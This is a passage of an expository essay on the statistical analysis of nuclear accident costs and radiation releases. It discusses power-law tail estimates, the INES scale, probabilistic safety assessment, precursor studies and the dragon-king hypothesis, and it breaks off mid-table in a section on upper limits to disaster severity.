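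Wheatley and colleagues, with Sovacool among them, expanded the list to 174 accidents for their 2015 preprint. Their interim summary from March 2016, *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*, counts 184. Their companion to the final paper, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016), in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, counts 216. Despite this growth, the number of accidents above $20 million only rose from 103 to 104. (The abstract of the final paper, which appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2017, gives yet another count: the two largest accidents and 173 others.)

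These lists cover the whole fuel cycle, including uranium mills, reprocessing plants and waste stores. The accident rate "per reactor" is the number of accidents at all these sites divided by the number of power reactors in operation.

The group at ETH Zurich then built a new database, which Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) described in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*. It held about 900 events, more than 90% of them with official sources, and they called it much higher in quality than Sovacool's list. Their totals leave out weapons plants, which operated under very different conditions. By 2021 the group had 1,250 events, which it described in *The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database*. Many of these are precursors, which removed some of the barriers against a severe accident but did not become one.

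### Costs and the official scale

For each accident, Wheatley and colleagues added up the destroyed property, emergency response, cleanup, evacuation, lost production, fines, and court and insurance claims, all in 2013 dollars. They valued each death at $6 million, the low end of the values that US agencies use. This choice makes little difference for the largest accidents. The companion paper attributes at least 573 deaths to the evacuation around Fukushima. Those deaths would add $3.4 billion, or 2% of the accident's estimated cost of $166 billion.

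The International Nuclear Event Scale (INES) of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the official alternative to cost as a measure of severity. It runs from 1 for an anomaly to 7 for a major accident, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Wheatley and colleagues distrust it, partly because the IAEA both promotes and regulates nuclear energy and publishes no historical list of scores. They found scores for only 72 of their 174 accidents, including 74% of those in Western Europe but 20% of those in North America. Among the accidents with scores, costs rose by a factor of about 2.7 per level. For its cost to fit this pattern, Fukushima would need a score of 10.6 instead of 7.

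INES isn't designed to measure cost, so a mismatch with cost is not necessarily a fault. The group's 2018 database paper makes the stronger criticism that INES underrates near misses. If an event has a 10% chance of becoming a level 7 accident and luck prevents it, INES rates it at most a 3. On a scale where each level is ten times as severe as the one below, a 10% chance of a level 7 accident would rate a 6.

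Cost has the opposite weakness, because it can be high when the danger was small. In 1997 the two reactors of the Cook plant in Michigan shut down for three years over concerns about their design. The shutdown cost $3.6 billion to $5 billion by the 2018 estimates, although the event scored only 1 on INES. An accident at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, killed two workers in 1999 and scored 4, but cost only $200 million to $300 million.

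### The fitted curves

Sornette and colleagues found a tail index (α) of 0.7 ± 0.1. They also found indices near 0.7 in each of five periods of 25 accidents (the periods must overlap, since the record has only 99 accidents). They concluded that safety measures had prevented many accidents without making those that still happened less likely to escalate. But this test could have detected only a very large change. If 15 of the 25 accidents in a period are above the threshold, the standard error of the index is about 0.18. The indices of two separate periods would then have to differ by about 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance variation.

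Hofert and Wüthrich obtained an index of 0.56 ± 0.07 from all 61 accidents above $20 million and 0.79 ± 0.19 from the 19 largest. Their other methods gave values between these two. All the estimates are below 1, so the mean cost is mathematically infinite, and Hofert and Wüthrich concluded that no finite premium could pay for unlimited insurance.

Wheatley and colleagues estimated the rate and the costs separately. They kept the Poisson model but let the rate per reactor of accidents above $20 million depend on the year t:

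λ_t = exp(β₀ + β₁(t − t₀)).

A single curve fitted to the years from 1970 has this rate falling by about 5% a year, from 0.016 accidents per reactor in 1970 to 0.002 in 2014. Separate curves for the years before and after Chernobyl fit better. The rate dropped around the time of Chernobyl, and its decline since is not statistically significant. The average since 1990 is 0.0034 ± 0.0006. The preprint recommends a current rate of 0.002 to 0.003, while the final version gives about 0.003, or slightly more than one accident a year for the world's 388 reactors.

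For costs, the preprint uses the 59 accidents after 1980. The tail index stays between 0.5 and 0.6 for any threshold from $20 million to $1 billion, and a power law predicts this kind of stability. With a tail index of α = 0.55, an accident above $20 million has a 12% chance of costing at least $1 billion and a 0.7% chance of costing at least as much as Fukushima.

The rate and the curve together give the time within which an accident of a certain size has a 50% chance of happening. With v reactors in operation, setting the chance of no such accident in T years to one half gives

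T = ln 2 / (λ · v · P(X ≥ x)).

For an accident as costly as Fukushima, λ = 0.003 and v = 388 give 0.693/(0.003 × 388 × 0.0070), or 85 years, and λ = 0.002 gives 128 years. The preprint's headline figure of 50 years is lower because it uses an even heavier tail above $1.1 billion, in case the largest accidents are dragon-kings, which do not follow the distribution of the smaller ones.

The published papers differ from the preprint in other ways besides the return periods. The revised costs in the table come from a University of Sussex news article, *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say* (Hakner, 2016).

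| | Preprint (2015) | Published papers (2016 and 2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per reactor-year | 0.002 to 0.003 | about 0.003 |
| Cost of Fukushima | $166 billion | $166 billion |
| Cost of Chernobyl | $32 billion | $259 billion |
| Cost of Three Mile Island | $2.8 billion | $11 billion |
| Share of all costs | Fukushima: about 60% | Chernobyl and Fukushima: 84% |
| 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima | within 50 years | within 60 to 150 years |
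| 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island | within 10 years | within 10 to 20 years |

The list of the 15 costliest accidents also changed. The preprint's list has five from the 1950s, including those at the Rocky Flats and Kyshtym weapons plants, but none of the five is in Hakner's list. The revision was incomplete, because the companion paper repeats the preprint's estimates of the loss with a 1% chance of being exceeded in a year, $54.3 billion and $331.6 billion, even though it states that the preprint used different data and methods. The interim summary puts the standard error of the return periods at about 50%.

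### Before and after Three Mile Island

The rate of accidents has clearly not been constant. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* calls the risk of accidents "low and declining", and Wheatley and colleagues also found that the number of costly accidents per reactor declined up to the late 1980s. But Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *How safe is nuclear power?*, found little or no effect of learning from past accidents, depending on the database they used.

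Changes in the tail are harder to establish. In the preprint, the median cost of accidents above $20 million fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterward. The cost distribution of the 44 earlier accidents declines exponentially at high costs, while that of the 59 later ones follows a power law. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave a 1.5% probability that two samples from the same distribution would differ at least this much. The same test found no change in the distribution after Chernobyl (p = 0.98).

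Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the response to Three Mile Island suppressed moderate accidents but not extreme ones. They also suspect that the industry began to report more small accidents. Hofert and Wüthrich noticed unusually many reports from the United States after 1979 and thought this might be an overreaction to Three Mile Island.

The costliest accidents help separate these explanations. The preprint lists 15 that cost at least $1.3 billion, of which 11 happened before 1980 and only 4 in the following 35 years, when many more reactors were running. Better reporting cannot explain this drop, since accidents on that scale are hard to overlook. But it could explain much of the fall in the median, because additional reports of $30 million accidents would lower the median even if safety had not changed. According to the companion paper, the most plausible explanation is that both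 safety and reporting improved.

The evidence that the tail became heavier is much weaker. It depends on the three costliest accidents in the preprint: Fukushima, Chernobyl, and one at Tsuruga, Japan, in 1995. All three came after 1980, and no accident before 1980 cost more than $8.2 billion. But if the three had been placed at random among the 103 accidents that cost more than $20 million, there would still have been an 18% chance that all three came after 1980. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test doesn't settle whether the tail became heavier, because it measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which is usually near the middle rather than in the tail.

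The tail can get heavier without extreme accidents becoming more common. Suppose a fleet of reactors would have 100 accidents, 10 of them extreme, but new rules prevent 50 of the 90 moderate ones. Extreme accidents then make up 20% of the total instead of 10%, but there are still only 10 of them. The preprint's conclusion that extreme accidents "became more frequent" is therefore stronger than its severity curves can support.

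The group's later cost estimates weaken the contrast further. The 2018 database paper puts Three Mile Island at $110 billion to $225 billion, because it includes the cost of safety upgrades at other plants worldwide. It puts the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant at $32 billion to $54 billion, again mostly for upgrades elsewhere. With these figures, two of the four costliest accidents at power plants happened before 1980, so the earlier period no longer has an obviously lighter tail. Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge that one could exclude the upgrades after Three Mile Island because they were beneficial. Without them, the accident cost roughly $10 billion to $25 billion.

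The choice of period still greatly affects extrapolation. The preprint's appendix fits three curves to the accidents of all years, without allowing for change over time. A single power law fits badly, while a lognormal and a pair of power laws joined at $800 million both fit well. The following probabilities come from the fitted parameters and assume an accident that costs at least $20 million.

| Curve | At least as costly as Fukushima | At least ten times as costly |
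|---|---|---|
| Power law, after 1980 (α = 0.55) | 1 in 140 | 1 in 500 |
| Single power law, all years (α = 0.43) | 1 in 50 | 1 in 130 |
| Two power laws, all years (α = 0.87 above $800 million) | 1 in 450 | 1 in 3,300 |
| Lognormal, all years | 1 in 610 | 1 in 13,000 |

Even without the single power law, which fits badly, the estimates differ by a factor of 4 at Fukushima's cost and 26 at ten times that cost. Extending the curve therefore requires deciding whether data from before 1980 are still relevant, and there have been too few very large accidents to settle that.

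### A few accidents, uncertain costs and changing reactors

One or two accidents dominate the total cost in the record, but they have less effect on the fitted tail index. If the 59 accidents after 1980 have an index of 0.55, removing Fukushima, then Chernobyl, then Tsuruga raises it to 0.59, 0.63 and 0.67. The remaining accidents still suggest an infinite mean, but they cannot show whether the power law continues beyond the largest cost among them.

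The cost estimates are also uncertain. Hakner's list gives a cost of $1.1 billion for a 1982 reactor accident at Chernobyl, separate from the 1986 disaster, but the 2018 database gives $10 million to $100 million. The Tsuruga accident is the third-costliest in both the preprint and Hakner's list, at $15.5 billion, but has no comparable entry in the 2018 cost tables. Sornette and colleagues used Sovacool's list but warned that it was not reliable enough for policy recommendations.

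An error in the cost of a single accident has little effect on the tail index, as with the disputed toll of Banqiao. Multiplying the cost of the 1986 Chernobyl accident by eight, as the published papers did, lowers the index for accidents after 1980 only from 0.55 to 0.54. Hofert and Wüthrich entered Fukushima at $28 billion, an early estimate, and using $166 billion would have lowered their index by 0.01. Errors that affect many accidents in the same way are more serious. For example, counting upgrades at other plants can change which period has the heavier tail.

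Some nuclear experts object that the accidents don't belong in one sample, because the industry redesigns its plants after each major one. After the chain reaction in an experimental Idaho reactor went out of control in 1955, designers had to ensure that a rise in power would tend to slow the reaction. Three Mile Island led to new emergency instructions and control-room simulators for individual plants. On this view, each accident happens to a different kind of plant from the one before, so statistics on past accidents describe plants that no longer exist.

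Wheatley and colleagues reply that people and firms also learn from accidents, yet insurers still find stable patterns in their losses. The group later added that most reactors belong to the same generation and come from a few vendors. Similar incidents have also preceded major accidents. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, as one did at Three Mile Island two years later. In 1999, twelve years before the tsunami at Fukushima, a storm flooded part of the Blayais plant in France and cut off some of its power.

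These replies justify using the record for reactors like those in it, but not for new designs. The companion paper limits its forecasts to the existing fleet, without any improvements made after Fukushima. Even within that fleet, North America had 0.0074 accidents costing more than $20 million per reactor-year from 1980 to 2014, three times Western Europe's rate. Part of that difference may come from reporting.

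### The dispute with probabilistic safety assessment

Engineers usually estimate nuclear risk from the bottom up, with probabilistic safety assessment (PSA). They list events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a lost power line, and follow each one through the failures of pumps, valves and operators that could come after it. They assign a probability to each step, then add up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in damage to the reactor core. The total is the core-damage frequency. The assessment for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland contains more than 200 starting events and 21,730 basic events, such as component failures or human errors.

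For existing reactors, these assessments typically give between one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years and one in 100,000, with large early releases of radiation about ten times rarer. Sornette and colleagues compared the costs that such assessments predict with Sovacool's list. The predicted frequency of accidents fell rapidly above $1 billion, and beyond that cost it was about 100 times too low. Hofert and Wüthrich found a similar gap. An assessment for the Mühleberg plant in Switzerland put the annual chance of a loss above $10 billion at about 1 in 10 million, while their curve for an average plant gave about 1 in 33,000.

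Sornette and colleagues used a simple model of escalation to show how careful engineers could be so far off. An accident moves from one stage to the next with probability β, and each new stage multiplies the additional damage by Λ. The probability of at least n further stages is βⁿ, and for large n the damage grows roughly in proportion to Λⁿ. A size x therefore takes about ln x/ln Λ stages, so

P(X ≥ x) ∝ β^(ln x/ln Λ) = x^(−|ln β|/ln Λ).

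This is a power law with tail index |ln β|/ln Λ. The curve from safety assessments corresponds to β = 0.90 and Λ = 1.05, which gives an index of 2.2. The observed costs correspond to β = 0.95 and Λ = 1.10, which gives 0.54. Raising each parameter by about 5% therefore makes the mean infinite. In the model, safety measures that prevent the initial fault lower the accident rate, while those that stop accidents from escalating lower β and make the tail lighter. However, Sornette and colleagues chose β and Λ to match the two curves rather than measuring how real accidents escalate, so the model offers a possible explanation for the gap but doesn't confirm it.

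Specialists in probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) reply that the comparison ignores the limits of most assessments. Many cover only normal operation or faults that begin inside the plant, and they are mainly meant to find weak points in one plant, not to estimate the total risk of the world's reactors. The costs being compared also differ somewhat, because Sovacool's list includes lost production and accidents at other kinds of nuclear facilities.

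Counting core-damage accidents avoids the problem of costs, but there have been very few of them. Commercial power plants have had three in about 15,000 reactor-years, if the three damaged reactors at Fukushima count as one accident. At a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the expected number is 1.5, and the chance of three or more is 19%. At 1 in 100,000, the expected number is 0.15, and the chance of three or more is 1 in 2,000. The record is therefore compatible with the high end of the usual range but not the low end, at least when all reactors and years are pooled.

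Precursors provide many more data. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has analyzed them since 1979 in a program that Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, describes. For each precursor, analysts estimate the probability that it would have led to core damage. The core-damage frequency is then approximately

(sum of these probabilities) / (reactor-years of operation).

If ten precursors in 1,000 reactor-years each had a 1% probability of leading to core damage, for example, the estimated frequency of core damage would be 1 in 10,000 reactor-years. Fukushima Daini, about 10 kilometers from Fukushima Daiichi, had a near miss. The same tsunami flooded both plants, but one of Daini's four external power lines survived, and the operators prevented core damage.

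Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, applied this method to reactors in the United States and found that the core-damage frequency fell by a factor of about 100 after Three Mile Island. They estimated an average of 0.6 per 10,000 reactor-years since 1980, with a range of 0.4 to 0.8. They concluded that recent frequencies are close to those of current safety assessments, below 1 in 10,000 and perhaps as low as 1 in 100,000 for plants with good safety systems and little exposure to natural hazards. This result is much more favorable than the group's earlier comparison of costs.

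Core-damage frequency measures how often severe accidents begin, while the cost curve describes how bad they get, so the frequency could have fallen a hundredfold without any change in the tail. The precursor method is not an independent check on probabilistic safety assessments (PSAs), because the probability for each precursor comes from a PSA model. In the United States, 30% of significant precursors between 2000 and 2010 involved sequences that the regulator's models had missed. For other countries, Wheatley and colleagues had to convert scores from the INES scale, which they consider unreliable, into probabilities. Their regional results depend on whether they include the worst events. Japan, South Korea and India together have a frequency of 1.4 in 10,000 without the 2011 events at the two Fukushima plants, which add another 12.1 in 10,000.

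The remaining disagreement may be modest for the very largest accidents. With 388 reactors, a core-damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year means one core-damage accident every 26 years. If one in ten of these causes a large release, that happens every 260 years. Under the preprint's power law with α = 0.55, an accident as costly as Fukushima happens every 120 to 185 years on average. The two figures differ by about a factor of two, although a large release need not cost as much as Fukushima did. If the core-damage frequency were 1 in 100,000, large releases would be ten times rarer and the gap would still be large.

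Newer studies still find evidence of a power law. Ayoub and Sornette (2022), in *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power risks*, found that the severities of precursors follow one, apart from a group of larger events that they consider dragon-kings. Pazsit and Avdic (2026), in *Search for Scaling Laws in Nuclear and Radiological Events*, used the ETH Zurich database and a separate one of radiological incidents, and concluded that the severity of nuclear events may follow a power law. In both databases, the times between events follow an exponential distribution, as do the times between plane accidents. This implies a steady rate of events, which is compatible with the earlier decline in accidents per reactor because the number of reactors was growing at the same time.

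Ayoub and Sornette attribute 95% of the risk to exogenous factors, meaning causes outside the system. If that is right, improving the reactors' internal systems could prevent many accidents and still leave most of the risk. They estimate that new designs focused on external causes could reduce Fukushima-scale accidents to about one every 300 years for the worldwide fleet.

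## Dragon-kings: disasters larger than the power law predicts

Wheatley and colleagues suspect that the worst nuclear accidents are more severe than a power law fitted to the rest would predict. They call these accidents dragon-kings, a term from their coauthor, the physicist Didier Sornette. If technological disasters include dragon-kings, a power law can fit ordinary accidents well and still badly underestimate the largest ones.

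### What counts as a dragon-king

*Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (Sornette, 2009) describes dragon-kings as extreme events that must meet two conditions: they are larger than the curve for smaller events predicts, and they come from an amplifying mechanism that was weak or absent in those smaller events. "King" refers to monarchs whose fortunes lie far beyond the power law for their subjects' wealth, and "dragon" to an animal unlike any other. Paris is one of Sornette's examples. French city sizes follow a power law with a tail index near 1, but Paris is several times larger than that law predicts, which Sornette attributes to centuries of centralized government.

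The dragon-king concept is a reply to the black swan, a rare and momentous event that surprises everyone, which Nassim Taleb popularized in a 2007 book. Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, connect black swans with power laws. If a single mechanism produces events of every size, a catastrophe is just a small event that did not stop growing, and nothing distinguishes it in advance. *Prediction* (2010) presents dragon-kings as a direct refutation of this view, because a separate mechanism may produce warning signs. A dragon-king that nobody foresaw is still a black swan, since "dragon-king" describes how an event arose and "black swan" describes what people expected.

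An invented record of 20 chemical accidents shows how hard it can be to recognize a dragon-king. Nineteen of them killed 100, 67, 50, 40 and so on down to 10 people, which are the typical sizes for ranks 2 to 20 under a power law with a tail index (α) of 1. The worst killed 2,000, ten times the typical 200 for its rank.

It may simply be the largest draw from the same distribution. The worst of 20 accidents would kill at least 2,000 people about 10% of the time. For any power law, the chance that the largest event is at least r times the second largest is r^(−α), regardless of the number of events. Here, the largest accident therefore has a 5% chance of being at least 20 times as deadly as the second. Nuclear costs have a heavier tail (α = 0.55), so the chance of at least a tenfold gap is 28%.

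But suppose investigators find that firebreaks contained the other 19 fires, while the worst one spread to a storage tank and sent toxic gas over a town. That accident would plausibly be a dragon-king. The death tolls are the same in both cases, so we could tell them apart only with evidence about how the accidents developed or with a longer record. If nobody had imagined such an accident, it would be a black swan in either case.

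### Feedback past a threshold

The clearest example of a dragon-king is a material breaking under stress. Small cracks in a composite emit bursts of sound whose energies follow a power law, but the final break releases many times more energy than the largest of these bursts. The mechanism is positive feedback, in which existing damage causes further damage. According to Sornette, the European aerospace industry routinely uses these sounds to assess the reliability of composite structures, such as rocket pressure tanks.

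Sornette's more general explanation applies to systems with many parts that each fail at some threshold. If the parts differ greatly and affect one another weakly, failures spread by varying amounts, and their sizes follow a power law. If the parts are similar and strongly connected, they tend to fail together, so some events involve the whole system. Sornette describes an experiment in which Osorio and colleagues tested this on rats with a drug that causes seizures by making neurons excite one another more strongly. In 9 rats on low doses, the energies of seizures followed a power law. In 19 rats on the highest tolerable doses, the distribution also had a hump at very large energies.

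Calculations that assume independent failures underestimate how often this kind of event happens. The Nasdaq falls 10% in one day about once in four years, or once in 1,000 trading days. If the days were independent, three such falls in a row would happen about once in 4 million years, yet markets have had many crashes of that size. Similarly, three safety barriers in a nuclear reactor that each fail once in 1,000 times will all fail together once in a billion times only if one failure does not make the others more likely.

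When a reactor loses its cooling, the fuel keeps producing heat. The metal around the fuel begins to react with steam, which releases hydrogen and more heat, and the heat speeds up the reaction. As long as the containment building holds, most of the radioactive material stays inside, even if the core melts. If pressure or an explosion breaks the containment, the material can escape, and the radiation then keeps workers away from the pumps and valves they need. At Fukushima Daiichi, an explosion at one reactor damaged cables and hoses that workers had laid for neighboring reactors.

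In the escalation model of Sornette and colleagues, an accident has some chance of growing to the next level of severity. Suppose 1,000 accidents reach magnitude 3, on a scale where each step is a tenfold larger release, and the chance of moving up each step is 50%. Then 250 reach magnitude 5 and 63 reach magnitude 7, in line with a power law. If containment fails at magnitude 5 and the chance of each further step rises to 95%, then 226 reach magnitude 7 and only 24 stop between 5 and 7, compared with 187 before. The record would then have a power law for small releases, a gap, and a cluster of very large ones near the point where the reactor has little left to release.

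### Testing for a separate regime

The usual way to fit the power law would let a suspected dragon-king influence the curve against which it is tested. Deleting it is also wrong, since a genuine power law produces some very large events. Wheatley and colleagues instead censor the suspects, which means that the fit uses the fact that they were larger than the other events but not how much larger. For n events above a threshold u, with k suspects, the estimate becomes

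α = (n − k) / [Σ ln(x_i/u) + k ln(c/u)],

where the sum covers the other events and c is the largest of them. Each suspect contributes the probability of exceeding c in place of the density at its own size. In the invented record, the tail index is 1.01 with the worst accident included, 1.30 with it deleted, and 1.13 with it censored. Censoring lowers the chance that the worst of 20 accidents kills at least 2,000 people from about 10% to 5%.

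The next step is to compare a model with one regime to a model with two. The logarithm of a power-law variable follows an exponential distribution, so the two-regime model for the logarithm y of the size above the threshold is

f(y) = π·α·exp(−αy) + (1 − π)·φ(y; μ, σ),

where φ is a normal density with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and π is the share of ordinary events. The ratio of the two models' likelihoods shows how much better the second regime makes the fit.

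Several outliers in one record can hide one another, a problem that Wheatley and Sornette (2015) call masking in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*. Earlier researchers studying daily returns on the Dow Jones index had tested whether the crash of October 19, 1987 was an outlier by comparing it with the next-largest fall. That fall was nearly as large, so they found nothing unusual. Wheatley and Sornette fitted the seven largest falls separately and found a tail index of 1.8, compared with 3.8 for the 193 below them. The opposite error is swamping, in which a test of several events at once labels ordinary ones as outliers because a true outlier is among them.

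An inward test for outliers starts with the largest event and works down, while an outward test starts with the smallest suspected outlier and works up. Wheatley and Sornette compared both tests with the two-regime model on simulated samples of 15 events, three of which were outliers close together. The inward test detected outliers in only 4% of the samples, the outward test in about 42%, and the two-regime model in 93%. However, the two-regime model also falsely detected outliers in 16% of the samples that had none, although its test was set to a false-positive rate of 10%.

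Choosing the wrong curve for the ordinary events causes more false alarms. In samples of 30 events whose tail was somewhat heavier than assumed, tests with a nominal error rate of 10% found nonexistent outliers 30% to 50% of the time. Directly comparing the two curves failed to reveal the mistake in half of these samples.

### Radiation releases and accident costs

The strongest evidence for nuclear dragon-kings comes from radiation releases. The Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale assigns a magnitude of log₁₀(20R) to a release of R terabecquerels, a unit of radioactivity. Wheatley and colleagues had magnitudes for 33 of their 174 accidents. Releases between magnitudes 2 and 5 closely follow a power law, but the four above 5 are all between 7 and 8: Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima, and the 1957 explosion of a nuclear waste tank at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union.

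For the 15 releases above magnitude 3.5, with the four largest censored, the fitted exponent is 0.72 ± 0.3 per unit of magnitude. Tenfold larger releases are then about half as common, which corresponds to a tail index of 0.31. Wheatley and colleagues find 0.72 similar to the 0.61 for costs, but 0.61 is already a tail index, so the comparable figure for releases is 0.31. The four largest releases lie far above the fitted line, and the two-regime model fits better than a single regime (p = 0.04). It gives each of the four at least a 94% probability of belonging to the separate regime, and the other 11 almost none.

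Wheatley and Sornette report the same parameter estimates, but with p = 0.01. They ran other tests and repeated them with the 20 largest releases.

| Test | 15 largest releases | 20 largest releases |
|---|---|---|
| One regime against two | p = 0.01 | p = 0.06 |
| Outward test | four outliers | no outliers |
| Inward test | p = 0.48 | p = 0.84 |
| Test of the gaps between events | p = 0.13 | p = 0.33 |

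Wheatley and Sornette reply that the inward and gap tests are weak when outliers form a cluster, and their simulations support this. They also prefer the smaller sample because the data bend away from a power law when smaller releases are included. But they chose the two-regime model and its normal distribution after seeing a cluster, and the p-values do not correct for that choice. The false alarms in their simulations also suggest that this model's p-values are somewhat too low with only 15 events.

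The sizes of the four releases are less surprising than they look on the graph. An exponent of 0.72 predicts that 1.2 of the 15 releases would reach magnitude 7, and the chance of four or more is about 3%. An exponent of 0.42, one standard error lower, predicts 3.4. The lack of releases between magnitudes 5 and 7 is stranger, since a single line through all 15 predicts about four. But most accidents in the database have no magnitude, and although many of these released little or no radiation, a few unmeasured medium-sized releases could fill the gap.

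The evidence that these accidents share a mechanism is even weaker. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that accidents above magnitude 5 become uncontrollable as failures cascade. Of these four accidents, only Fukushima clearly fits an account in which containment fails. At Three Mile Island the containment building held, and almost all of the release was xenon and krypton, which disperse without contaminating land. Kyshtym was not a reactor accident, and Chernobyl had no full containment building.

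For costs, the suspected dragon-kings are Fukushima, Chernobyl and the 1995 accident at Tsuruga, whose cost is doubtful. Wheatley and colleagues tested these three with a range of thresholds and found p-values of about 0.09 to 0.11. They noted that the largest costs seem to continue the same straight line, and they kept the single power law as their main model. Wheatley and Sornette, however, found significant results with several tests when they used only the 8 to 19 costliest accidents, and concluded that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon-kings.

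Neither record has enough large accidents to settle the matter. Wheatley and colleagues themselves acknowledged the general problem in their 2018 study of precursors, writing that the rarity of severe accidents makes a purely statistical assessment of risk "very limited". Ayoub and Sornette later found a dragon-king regime using many more events, but these were precursors they scored with safety-assessment models, so the finding does not independently confirm the pattern in radiation releases.

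### Records without dragon-kings

In other fields, the largest events often lie on the power law or below it. David Roodman, who studied the risk solar storms pose to power grids, argued that the chance of extreme storms falls faster than a power law predicts. Sachs and colleagues, whose results Sornette and Ouillon summarize, found no dragon-kings among landslides, wildfires or volcanic eruptions. Even the eruption of Toba in Indonesia about 73,000 years ago, which ejected 2,800 cubic kilometers of material, was no larger than expected from the curve for smaller eruptions.

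The result can also depend on which events are used to fit the curve. Janczura and Weron studied insurance losses from catastrophes between 1990 and 2004. The two largest losses were outliers when they fitted a power law to all the events, but even Hurricane Andrew and the September 11 attacks were consistent with the curve when they fitted it only to the upper tail. In a similar disagreement over stock market losses, Sornette and Ouillon argue that a tail with a different distribution from the rest is itself evidence of a second regime. But a power law usually holds only above some threshold, so the tail can differ from the smaller events without a special mechanism.

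Epidemics provide a test with much larger death tolls. Wheatley and Sornette fitted a power law with a tail index of 1.05 to 168 epidemics since 1960 that killed more than 300 people. They then tested 14 epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths, 13 of them from before 1960, and concluded that all 14 were outliers. The smallest, a cholera outbreak in Egypt in 1947, killed 10,276 people and had a p-value of 0.002. That p-value is hard to reconcile with their fitted power law, under which about four of 168 epidemics would be at least that deadly.

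The influenza pandemic of 1918 is a much better candidate. If 168 epidemics followed that curve, the chance that at least one would kill 50 million people or more is about 1 in 1,800. Wheatley and Sornette also identify plausible amplifiers in troop movements, which spread the virus, and wartime censorship, which delayed countermeasures. But medicine and sanitation had changed by 1960, so the later epidemics may be a poor guide to what was normal in 1918. The database also largely excludes pandemics, and the researchers added four large ones by hand. Combining national outbreaks with a few selected pandemics can create outliers even if all pandemics follow a single power law.

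Defenders of the theory can reasonably answer the claim that it finds dragon-kings everywhere, since tests by Pisarenko and Sornette identified London and Paris as dragon-kings but no German city. They also argue that a separate regime can exist even where the overall curve falls below a power law. For example, the largest rainfall events are rarer than a power law predicts, but Peters and colleagues found that much of the extreme tail consists of hurricanes, which draw energy from warm seas in a way that ordinary storms do not. This is a good argument for studying mechanisms, but it also means that the absence of events above the power law cannot refute the theory. The theory therefore needs independent evidence of a mechanism in each case.

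### What a second regime does to extrapolation

If runaway accidents form their own regime, the exceedance probability is the sum of two parts:

P(X ≥ x) = π·P(ordinary accident ≥ x) + (1 − π)·P(runaway accident ≥ x).

Small accidents give a good estimate of the first term but little information about the second. Suppose a record has 1,000 accidents and no runaways. The true share of runaways could still be as high as 0.3%, since at that share there would be a 5% chance of seeing none. A power law with α = 1 puts the probability of an accident 100,000 times the threshold at 1 in 100,000. If runaways reach that size, the true probability could be 300 times higher without conflicting with the record. Observing a single runaway still leaves the estimate imprecise. The invented record has one runaway among 20 accidents, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 25% for the true share.

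The models for radiation releases show that the straight line can also overestimate the probability of large events. The following probabilities of a release above magnitude 3.5 come from the fitted parameters.

| Model | Magnitude 7 or more | Magnitude 8 or more | Magnitude 9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law with the four largest censored | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Single power law through all 15 releases | 12% | 7% | 4% |
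| Two regimes | 30% | 6% | 1% |

At magnitude 7, the two-regime model gives nearly four times the probability of the line fitted to the smaller releases. At magnitude 9, it gives a lower probability than either line, because it assumes that runaway releases cluster around magnitude 7.7. Four events are too few to tell whether that assumption is right.

For accident costs above $1.1 billion, Wheatley and colleagues use a heavier tail, with an index of 0.4 instead of 0.55. This doubles the probability of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima and triples the probability of one at least ten times as costly. The estimate of 0.4 comes from five accidents and has a standard error of 0.19, so it is compatible with no change in the tail.

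Earthquakes show the danger of assuming that the largest events have a characteristic size. Some seismologists proposed that each fault produces large earthquakes of a typical magnitude, which would be dragon-kings relative to the smaller ones. According to Sornette and Ouillon, hazard maps based on this idea treated a magnitude 9 earthquake off Tohoku, Japan, as essentially impossible, but one happened in March 2011 and caused the tsunami that flooded Fukushima Daiichi.

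## Whether the severity of a disaster has an upper limit

A power law sets no upper limit on the size of an event. Trujillo's curve for industrial accidents implies that about one accident in 100 million would kill more than 8 billion people, which is roughly the world's population. An accident can't kill more people than are alive, so the true curve must end somewhere before that point.

The limit on an accident's severity is usually physical. A dam can release only the water behind it, and a chemical plant only the gas in its tanks. The harm depends on how many people are within reach. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (2015) lists limits for other kinds of loss: a firm cannot lose more than its capital, and a war cannot kill more people than exist. But even when each loss is limited, one event can cause many of them. Reinsurance contracts usually have a maximum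 payout, but a reinsurer with many contracts on the same risk can lose that amount many times over. Similarly, the 1975 typhoon in China destroyed dozens of dams at once.

Nobody disputes that a limit exists. The difficulty is finding where it lies, and whether the curve starts to bend long before it.

### How a limit changes the average

With any upper limit, the mean is finite. If a power law with tail index α runs from a threshold u to a limit H and stops there,

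mean = α/(1 − α) × (H^(1−α) − u^(1−α)) / (u^(−α) − H^(−α)).

When α is below 1 and H is far above u, the mean grows roughly in proportion to H^(1−α). With α = 0.55, raising the limit H tenfold multiplies the mean by about 2.8.

Wheatley and colleagues used this formula for nuclear accidents, of which about one a year costs more than $20 million. They expect losses of about $1.5 billion a year if no accident can cost more than Fukushima ($166 billion), and about $5.5 billion a year if the limit is ten times higher. These figures match their model with a heavier tail above $1.1 billion, although their table lists them under the plain power law. The labels on the two rows seem to be swapped, and the table below corrects them.

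| Largest possible cost | Mean cost per accident, α = 0.55 throughout | Mean cost per accident, heavier tail above $1.1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $166 billion (Fukushima) | $1.4 billion | $1.5 billion |
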